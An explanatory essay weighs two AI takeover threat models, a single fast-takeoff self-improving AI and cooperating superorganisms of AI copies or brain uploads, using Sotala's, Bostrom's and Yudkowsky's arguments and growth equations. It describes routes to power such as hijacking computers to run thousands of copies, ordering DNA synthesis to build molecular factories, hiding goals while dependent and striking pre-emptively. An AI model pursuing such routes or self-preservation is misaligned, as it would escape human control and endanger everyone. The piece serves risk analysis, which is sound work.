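# Cooperative superorganisms of AIs or uploads and single fast-takeoff AI: which is the greater threat?

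## The two threats and where the comparison comes from

People who worry that machines could one day overpower humanity have usually pictured a single AI system that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement speeds up the next, and within weeks or months nothing on Earth can compete with it. A less familiar scenario involves many machine minds, which could be AI programs or software copies of human brains, with perhaps none of them much cleverer than a gifted person. They are strong because they work together far more closely than people can, to the point where the group behaves like one organism, as an ant colony does.

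The comparison between the two owes much to Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk. In a 2012 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate on the subject, he argued that even readers who think a self-improving AI could never quickly pull ahead should fear a "co-operative explosion", a jump in power that comes from a new, tighter kind of cooperation rather than greater individual intelligence. He also thought that even if no one group could take over, this would be little comfort to ordinary people caught in the conflict.

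In his post, Sotala called tightly cooperating groups of a new kind a major risk in their own right. In the same passage, he granted that a self-improving AI would be dangerous too, and added that he had no idea what a mind a thousand times faster than his own could do. He claimed that these are two separate reasons to worry and that refuting one does not refute the other, but he left open which threat is greater.

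He had been circling the idea for some years. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a message to a mailing list, complained that most discussion and fiction about uploaded minds assumed societies of separate individuals, for no better reason than that all present societies are like that. His example was the economist Robin Hanson, whose analysis let people copy digital minds freely but kept the copies human in every other way, so that each remained an independent person. The 2012 post grew out of Sotala's re-reading of a debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one AI could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Both men kept touching on cooperation, Sotala thought, and neither quite took it up. (The evolutionary half of his argument came from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on group loyalty.)

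Sotala repeats the pairing in his more academic work. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists the gains a digital mind could make by rewriting itself alongside those it could make by copying itself and cooperating perfectly with the copies. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) includes a table that gives "individual takeoff" and "collective takeoff" as alternative sources of an AI's power, but none of the four scenarios he uses to illustrate the scheme involves collective takeoff.

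### The terms

An upload, also called an emulation or em, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), describes the usual proposal for making one in a footnote to a scenario in which uploads compete until nothing human is left. The brain would be frozen, sliced and scanned at high resolution. Software would then reconstruct a map of the neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections, and a computer would run the map using models of how the parts work. A chatbot trained on someone's writings would not count as an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a diary. The model can imitate the author's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that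 the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

A superorganism is a group whose members act for shared aims and will sacrifice themselves for the group. Biologists use the word for ants and similar animals. On LessWrong it usually means a collection of uploads, as Altair and Sotala note in the forum's entry on the term, and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* uses it the same way. AI programs that shared their aims and accepted deletion for the good of the group would also qualify. A company would not, because its employees lack value sharing, which means having the same final aims rather than just having reasons to trade or obey rules. They cooperate because the company pays them, and if it fails they can find other jobs.

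An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, each gain making the next one easier or faster. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) have it end in systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". Bostrom models the process with a single equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, sets out:

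rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A fixed team of human engineers supplies roughly constant effort, but once the system improves itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows only linearly, without an intelligence explosion.

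A fast takeoff is an AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months, too quick for others to respond. Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days and calls months or years "moderate", while under LessWrong's entry on *AI takeoff*, a hard takeoff can last months. The exact cut-off matters less than whether others have time to respond. A government that needs a year to pass a law can't legislate in time for a rise that takes three months. An intelligence explosion is only one way such a rise could happen. Sotala's 2018 list also includes hardware overhang, in which enough computing power to run the right software on a huge scale already exists when that software arrives.

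A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, whether a machine, a government or an alliance. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which there are several powerful agents or groups and none dominates. A singleton need not be bad, since a democratic world republic could be one, and it need not be a single mind. Bostrom allows that a whole population could form a singleton just by coming to hold the same values. So either a superorganism or a lone machine would be a singleton if it had no rivals. Yudkowsky explains in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The number of minds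 therefore separates the two threats less clearly than the source of their power, which is better thinking for the single AI and better cooperation for the superorganism.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to take complete control of the world a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala thought this was too high a threshold for judging danger, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without such an advantage, for example by destroying civilisation and itself in the same attack. He added the major strategic advantage, which is enough power "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", and defined a catastrophe as ten million deaths or more. The lower threshold matters especially when there are several AIs. Sotala argues that if two AIs could each win control by preparing for long enough, both have a reason to strike early, because the other might move first. An AI in this position might attack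 despite poor odds and kill hundreds of millions of people without gaining control.

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, his word for intellect far beyond the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, the summary that Grace's reading group used, describes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

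The single system in the fast-takeoff story is a speed or quality superintelligence, or both, and the cooperating group is a collective one. The match is loose because an ant colony is a superorganism but not very intelligent, and a collective superintelligence might consist of members who cooperate only for pay. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. If he is right, the two threats differ most in their early stages, before either has had time to turn into the other.

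### Three senses of "greater threat"

One threat can be greater than another because it is more likely, would do more harm, or would be harder to stop. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a threat that is greater in one sense can be smaller in another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single system has a 2 per cent chance of taking off this century and would kill all eight billion people if it did. A cooperative group has a 10 per cent chance of forming and turning hostile, and would kill 100 million. Suppose also that an emergency shutdown of data centres would stop the single system half the time, because it runs in a few places, but the group only one time in ten, because its members are everywhere. The hostile group is then five times as likely as the takeoff and much harder to stop, but the takeoff would kill eighty times as many people.

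Multiplying chance by deaths does not settle which threat is greater either. If nobody attempts a shutdown, the single system leads, with 160 million expected deaths against the group's 10 million. But if the group's toll were two billion, still only a quarter of humanity, the group would lead with 200 million. On the original numbers, the shutdown plan saves 80 million expected lives from the single system and one million from the group, so the single system, which is easier to stop, is also more worth preparing for.

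Sotala's claim is consistent with all of these rankings, since it requires only that the group's probability and toll be large. A claim that one threat is greater than the other requires more, and its meaning depends on which of the three senses of "greater" is intended.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded a human or a mouse. Emulating a brain means recording its activity while the animal is alive, mapping its wiring after death, and running a model built from both. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Wiring maps are further along. Complete ones exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons. The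 most recently publicised map, made by the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and partners, covers the male fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain (2026), *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The largest piece of human brain mapped at comparable resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

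A demonstration in March 2026 made the field look more advanced than this. The start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and called it an upload. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, Eon aims to upload a mouse within two years. The brain model dates from 2024, and *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of it were measured. Only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from the measured map. A separate program predicted which chemical signal each contact uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell. The model still has scientific value, since researchers tested its predictions on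 live flies and some held up.

The lifelike movement is much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked in a highly realistic way, even though worms have no legs.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and names the shortage of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, expects the first human emulation in the next few decades, not the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human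 brain simulation* gives much the same estimate. These are guesses by people close to the work, and the gap between a fly's brain and a human's is large enough that they could be badly wrong.

Groups of AI agents need none of this. An agent here is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps, and developers already run many copies of one model side by side and have them divide up the work. The upload version of the cooperative threat has to wait for advances in neuroscience. The AI version depends on whether groups that people can already build would come to share aims, and would keep cooperating when doing so put their members at a disadvantage.

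## The view that a single self-improving system is the greater threat

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned Good's certainty.

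Good's passage ends with the intelligence explosion. The view that a single system is the greater threat also requires that the first project to reach the explosion leaves its rivals behind, and that its lead gives it control, so that one set of aims governs the future. Either claim could be false even if Good was right.

### From better machines to control of the world

Gains compound only if each improvement makes possible another of roughly the same size, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If an AI makes itself 10 per cent more capable and each gain leads to another 10 per cent, its capability more than doubles after eight rounds and keeps growing. If each gain is only half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), its capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

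Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to keep producing gains. He argues that people invented farming, science and computers but could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could improve itself by buying more computing power or rewriting its own code. He also points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in ability did not become exponentially harder to find. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about AI research because natural selection and engineers find improvements in very different ways.

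He also sets out the opposite case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If designing minds is like that, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.

Even if one system's gains compound, its rivals' gains might too. In the 2008 debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed factors that determine how far the leading competitor in a field pulls ahead. Yudkowsky put most weight on cumulative advantage, where past wins help a competitor win again, and on a factor he added and called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. For example, a company that designs better software for AI research can use it straight away to work on the next version,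 whereas a company that designs a better lawnmower earns some money from it.

To turn its lead into control, the AI has to be able to act outside its computer. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, it first rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more hardware. It then works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of them within 72 hours. It uses the results to build molecular factories, and uses those to build much faster processors. By then it hardly needs human industry. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it make itself a singleton. The protein scenario is speculation, and the view could hold without it, but there must be some way for an AI that is good at AI research to gain power in the world.

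When Hanson seemed to equate a dominant competitor with an "unfriendly" one, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly, as long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. He fears a mind that powerful with the wrong aims.

### The growth model

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to each improvement:

dI/dt = I^k

Here I is the AI's intelligence, which starts at 1, t is time in years, and the left-hand side is how fast intelligence rises. The exponent k measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. Doubling the AI's intelligence multiplies its speed of improvement by 2^k, which is about 1.4 if k is 0.5, 2 if k is 1, and 4 if k is 2. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of the leader's intelligence to that of a rival on the same curve but three months behind.

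| k | Intelligence after t years | After one year | Leader ÷ rival at 0.9 years | Leader ÷ rival at 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1 ÷ (1 − t) | no finite value | 3.5 | 26 |

With k at 2, the leader's intelligence reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and the formula diverges at the end of the year. Four days before then, the leader reaches 100, while the rival, who started three months later, is still below 4. With k at 1 the leader stays 28 per cent ahead for ever, and with k at 0.5 the rival slowly catches up in relative terms. So the claim that rivals fall further and further behind in proportion to the leader holds only if k is above 1.

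Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of models like this one, treats it as a sign that something left out of the equation, such as a limit on hardware, must slow growth before that date. The curve could still fit well until then, and intelligence could rise a great deal in the meantime.

The value of k depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance, the two quantities in Bostrom's equation, change as intelligence grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives such an exponent from the economist Charles Jones's model of research:

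rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology they have reached, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is above 0, because new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Now let AIs do the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. The number of AI workers is then the available computing power multiplied by A. Putting that in place of L gives A an extra exponent of λ, so with computing power held fixed the total exponent is

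k = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore explodes only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra workers add more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away.

This version of the model describes something slightly different from Good's machine. As A rises, the same chips can run more AI workers, each no cleverer than before, and the paper calls the result a "labour explosion". These workers count as a single system only if they share one set of aims, so the best-developed mathematics behind the single-system view is partly about many AIs rather than one.

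### Why people disagree about k

Nobody has watched an AI improve itself without human help, so estimates have to come from elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the corresponding number well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries had to keep adding researchers to keep progress steady. But the dispute is about what happens when a product can do the research that improves it, which better wheat cannot do.

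The answer also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, and their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same process can therefore have k equal to 1 on one scale and 0 on another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that the choice of scale matters less for whether growth diverges, since a quantity and its logarithm either both go to infinity or both stay finite.

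A more serious problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI development goes in rounds. Engineers, or AIs, design a model, train it, and only then have a better model to work with. If every round takes the same time, intelligence can't become infinite by any particular date, because only finitely many rounds fit before it. With k at 2 and rounds of one year, the model gives 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is very fast growth but always finite. Intelligence can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds keep getting shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out such a case in 1985. If one doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

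*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that rounds of self-improvement are very unlikely to shrink towards zero length, because training runs and chip manufacture take some minimum time. It considers a milder path quite plausible, in which progress speeds up from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one and eventually flattens out. This weakens the most extreme version of the argument, but the milder path could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress each year, and a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

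### Why one system might be worse than many

Holders of this view usually grant that several hostile AIs would also be dangerous. They think a single one is worse partly because it would give little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that together are larger than the first, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1.

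Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered another twelve inches, and the count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Each neutron was producing 1.0006 new ones on average, some of them after a delay. Without the delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate all this in advance because he understood uranium. Nobody understands minds well enough to make such a calculation about them, and Yudkowsky does not claim that an AI would behave like a reactor.

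Outsiders might find out even later than the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. It also warns that new data may not settle whether an explosion is coming, because experts who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

People would also have less bargaining power against a single dominant system. In a world with several powerful groups, people can offer one of them help against another, or at least hope that the groups hold each other back. A system with a decisive strategic advantage has no rival to fear and can take what it would otherwise have to bargain for. This applies only once the system has that advantage. While it still depends on people for chips and electricity, it has reasons to make deals, though it also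 has reasons to hide its goals. The argument also assumes that many AIs would stay divided, which is disputed.

The lack of a second attempt seems to be the strongest of these reasons. Developers normally find a flaw in one model and correct it in the next. If a flawed model builds the next one, it may pass the flaw on, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

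All of these reasons concern how much harm a takeoff would do and how hard it would be to stop, not how likely one is.

### Can one project keep its gains to itself?

A single system can stay ahead of all others only if its improvements stay inside the project that made them. Hanson centred his 2008 attack on this requirement. He imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything secret until it could suddenly "take over the world" by dominating most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

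Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. This was as good a start as UberTool could have had, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

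Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams in which people do the thinking, but weaker evidence about tools that do the research themselves. Yudkowsky thought this difference explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

Hanson's broader reply was that ideas leak. Competitors copy what they can see, and they copy more easily when they share standards. He thought this was why farming and industry had spread to many groups, while the ancestors of present-day life seem to have wiped out every other form. Rivals can also buy a share in the gains. A leader that needs other firms' parts passes some of its winnings on to them, and firms that own stakes in each other mind less who wins. (His own picture of the future, in which competition and trade keep any one AI in check, builds on this.)

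Yudkowsky accepted that leaks between AI projects matter but doubted they would be large. He argued that projects with conflicting aims, racing to succeed first, have less reason to share than Engelbart, who shared the mouse with fellow scientists whose goals were much like his own. He added that any number of people can use a good design, but only one can control a given computer, so an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against other AIs.

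The growth model helps to show how fast ideas would have to leak for a rival to keep up. Suppose the rival in the table copies each of the leader's designs three months late and has enough computers to run them. If k is 1 or below, the rival stays within 30 per cent of the leader, but if k is 2, the copies arrive too late to help. The argument therefore still holds if some ideas leak, as long as they leak slowly compared with growth. Hanson's examples are technologies that took years or centuries to spread, so they can't be used to judge whether a three-month delay would be short enough.

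Secrecy also costs money, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that could pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so a company could keep its model private for some time. But they expect that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and further growth. A secret project would do best if it could greatly improve its software on the chips it already owned.

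### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out from public data which side of 1 the exponent is on. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

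They put the first number at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They put the last at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They had almost no evidence for the middle number, so they calculated that it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

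The paper estimates the real figure from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 per cent a point, which the paper calls very likely an overestimate. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. On these numbers, AI is helping to improve AI, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

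The margin is uncertain. The paper lists one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the rough estimate of 9 per cent. Correcting the growth rate of research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

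An acceleration might also be narrower than the single-system view requires. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably speed up first in work that computers can check easily, such as code and mathematics. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. And an AI that was very good at improving training algorithms might still be poor at the messier work of turning a research lead into power over the world.

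Twenty-two researchers took a more worried view on 28 September 2026. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work at the frontier, and compress years of progress into months or less. The group cites Anthropic's report that in August its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI has reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The researchers think AI could carry out most months-long research projects within two years, according to 정 (2026) in *AI가 AI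 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

They don't treat an explosion as certain. The Greek site InfoCom (2026) reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* that they acknowledge obstacles including limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns. Their warning is also compatible with the economists' result, because it concerns what could happen once AIs do all of the research, while the 9 per cent describes a period when people still did much of it. The automation figures come from the companies themselves, and a company can automate a quarter of its research work without progress becoming a quarter faster.

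GovAI's summary adds that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and the single-system view depends most on this claim. The 2026 figures give it mixed support. At least two companies are automating their research at about the same time, but they measure it so differently that their reports do not show which is ahead. They should stay fairly close together if k is 1 or less, but if it rises well above 1, a lead of a few months could be enough to put one far ahead.

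## The view that a cooperative group is a major threat in its own right

The equation dI/dt = I^k has no term for cooperation. If k is well below 1, no AI is likely to gain a large lead over its rivals, but a group of AIs or uploads might still overpower humanity by cooperating much better than people can. Sotala took this possibility seriously because living things have gained power through cooperation several times.

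### The argument from evolution

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky explained the great steps in the history of life as gains in something like intelligence, the ability to search through many possibilities and find the few that work. Sotala proposed a different explanation for the same steps, that cells, wasps and humans had all become powerful by forming superorganisms. Organisms that had lived separately joined together, divided up the work, and from then on competed as one unit.

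Cooperative groups usually fail because some members cheat. If some animals in a herd spend energy standing guard, an animal that enjoys the protection but never takes a turn has more energy left for breeding, so guards become rare over the generations. Bodies and insect colonies avoid this problem because their members can hardly breed except through the group. A skin cell cannot start a new body, and most worker ants leave breeding to the queen. Selection then favours groups that work well as wholes. The arrangement can still break down, as when a line of cancer cells multiplies at the body's expense, though those cells nearly always die when the body does.

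Humans can act somewhat like a superorganism. Sotala adopted Haidt's view that people evolved mental habits that let them set their own interests aside for a while and act for a group. Political tribalism is one result. War brings these habits out most strongly, and Haidt quotes former soldiers for whom fighting alongside others was the high point of their lives. But when the soldiers go home, they have their own worries again. Unity also worsens people's thinking, since loyalty to a group often means believing whatever the group believes.

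Sotala concluded that new superorganisms would be a major risk to humanity if they were larger and more cohesive than human groups and didn't depend on poor reasoning to stay together. He added that many ways of creating one could give it values quite unlike human ones.

The biological comparison is less alarming than it first looks, because animals took over only some ways of life and bacteria still live almost everywhere. But bacteria have survived partly because they can live on things that larger organisms don't use. People might not fare as well, because they need land, energy and paid work, and a group of digital minds would compete with them for all three.

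These mergers have also been rare and slow, so they are poor evidence of how likely or how fast a merger of digital minds would be. How digital minds would differ from cells, ants and people is better evidence.

### Why a company is a weaker kind of group

Companies, governments and churches can already do things that no individual can, but Sotala argues that their power is limited. They can do more at once by adding people, but they can't make anyone think faster, and they become less efficient as they grow. Smaller groups inside them also pull them away from their original goals. Sotala gives these limits in reply to the objection that AI might only give such groups more of a power they already have.

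The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups struggle to work toward a common goal. Suppose an industry has 1,000 companies of equal size, and every $10,000 spent on lobbying brings the industry $1 million in benefits, shared equally. A company that spends $10,000 gets back only $1,000, so each company leaves the lobbying to the others, and none of them lobby. A company that made up a fifth of the industry would get back $200,000, so it would pay for some lobbying itself, but less than would be best for the whole industry. A thousand copies of one mind with one shared aim would each count the full $1 million as a gain, so each would contribute.

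Sotala makes the same point by contrasting a company with a cell. A cell's parts die with it, so none of them can gain by failing to support it, whereas employees can find other jobs if their company closes.

One reader of his 2012 post pointed out that this contrast could weaken if companies owned the computers that uploads ran on. Such an upload could not easily resign, and it might stop running if the company failed. Most of its friends would be colleagues. It would depend on its employer much as a part depends on a cell, but this would not necessarily make it loyal, and it might spend its time looking for a way to leave.

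Another reader argued that soldiers cooperate more like a superorganism than office workers do, so if this kind of cooperation were generally better, armies should beat companies at dangerous jobs such as coal mining. The reader doubted that they would. This is a fair challenge to the idea that readiness to die for the group always makes a group more productive, but a weaker one to the claim about digital minds, because a deleted copy is easier to replace than a skilled miner.

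### Does the argument need group selection?

Haidt explains human loyalty by group selection. On this theory, groups whose members made sacrifices for each other beat groups whose members didn't, so the habit spread even though it harmed the individuals who had it. Biologists have long distrusted such explanations, because selfish members should multiply within each group faster than unselfish groups can replace selfish ones. The biologist Jerry Coyne was among those who criticised Haidt for relying on group selection.

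Most biologists prefer to explain self-sacrifice by kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton summed up in a short rule. A gene for helping others spreads if

r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. r measures how closely the two are related. It is 1 for identical twins and 0.5 for full siblings, so a gene for helping full siblings spreads if they gain more than twice what the helper loses. Many biologists think group selection and kin selection are two ways of doing the same calculation. A few disagree, including Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who rejected the equivalence in 2010.

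Sotala's argument about machines holds whichever side is right. Exact copies of a mind are like identical twins, with a relatedness (r) of 1, so selection would favour any sacrifice that helped the other copies more than it harmed the one making it. The cells of a body are almost as closely related. Kin selection therefore predicts the strongest cooperation among copies, where Sotala also expects it.

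If Haidt is wrong, the argument loses its evidence from humans. Tribalism might have evolved only because people who resemble you are more likely to be your relatives or to return a favour. Human armies and nations would then be alliances of individuals rather than examples of unrelated organisms merging their interests. That would make it harder to predict from evolution that AIs from different developers, or uploads of different people, would form one superorganism.

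Hamilton's rule also describes which traits spread over many generations, not what a newly copied mind wants. If a selfish man is copied, each copy cares only about himself. The two would fight over the last seat in a lifeboat, even though they would describe their values in the same words. Copying therefore produces a superorganism only if the original cares about something beyond itself or someone changes what the copies care about.

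### Three routes to a co-operative explosion

Sotala describes three kinds of digital group that could avoid this problem: copies of an AI, copies of an upload, and minds that join together.

An AI is the simplest case because its designers could leave out self-interest from the start. All the copies would then have the same goals, and none would need to watch the others for cheating. A mind without a survival instinct might still protect itself, since it can't pursue its goals if it no longer exists. But a copy has much less reason to do so if thousands of others will continue its work.

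The group could also grow quickly. Raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 by the estimates Sotala used, and the child takes two or three decades to become a productive adult. A digital mind can copy itself whenever it has enough hardware to run the copy. Sotala estimated in 2012 that one mind could run 12,000 copies by hijacking other people's computers. He assumed that it could take over as many machines as the best criminals of the time, that home computers would be a hundred times as powerful as they were then, and that a mind would need 10^13 calculations a second. The estimate depends heavily on the last figure. The lowest requirement he cites for running an upload in real time is 10^18 calculations a second, which is more than the whole stolen network could provide.

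Copies of an upload would have human motives, so the group would have to be copied from someone who thinks deletion is acceptable as long as other copies survive. Shulman's argument is mainly about such groups.

### Joining minds together

Minds that were never copies of each other could also end up with shared aims. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe what they call mind coalescence, in which artificial connections join two or more brains as if they were parts of one brain. Eventually, anything one mind could consciously remember, the others could too.

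Sotala and Valpola model coalescence on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it, each half can develop its own attention, knowledge and preferences, which they interpret as two conscious minds. Coalescence would do the reverse, connecting separate minds so that they become one.

Sotala and Valpola consider three ways to join minds. Surgeons could wire living brains together directly, which would probably take millions of connections. By comparison, one implant they cite, which let a patient move a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes. People could instead have an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain. The brain would need months or years to learn to use it, but two people whose extensions followed a common standard could then link up quickly. Full uploads could be joined through programming,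 because adding a connection between neurons in two simulated brains might be no different from adding one inside a single brain. Sotala and Valpola expected the exocortex to arrive before full uploading, though they acknowledged skipping over most of the practical difficulties.

Merging would remove several causes of bad teamwork. Two members could each check that the other really shared the group's goal, and if their desires became the same, neither would have a reason to leave the work to the other. Each would know what the other was doing, so they wouldn't duplicate work. They could also combine knowledge in ways that conversation doesn't allow. An economist and a physicist may each know half of a useful connection between their fields, but neither knows that the other half exists, so neither can ask about it. If their minds merged, they could connect the two halves.

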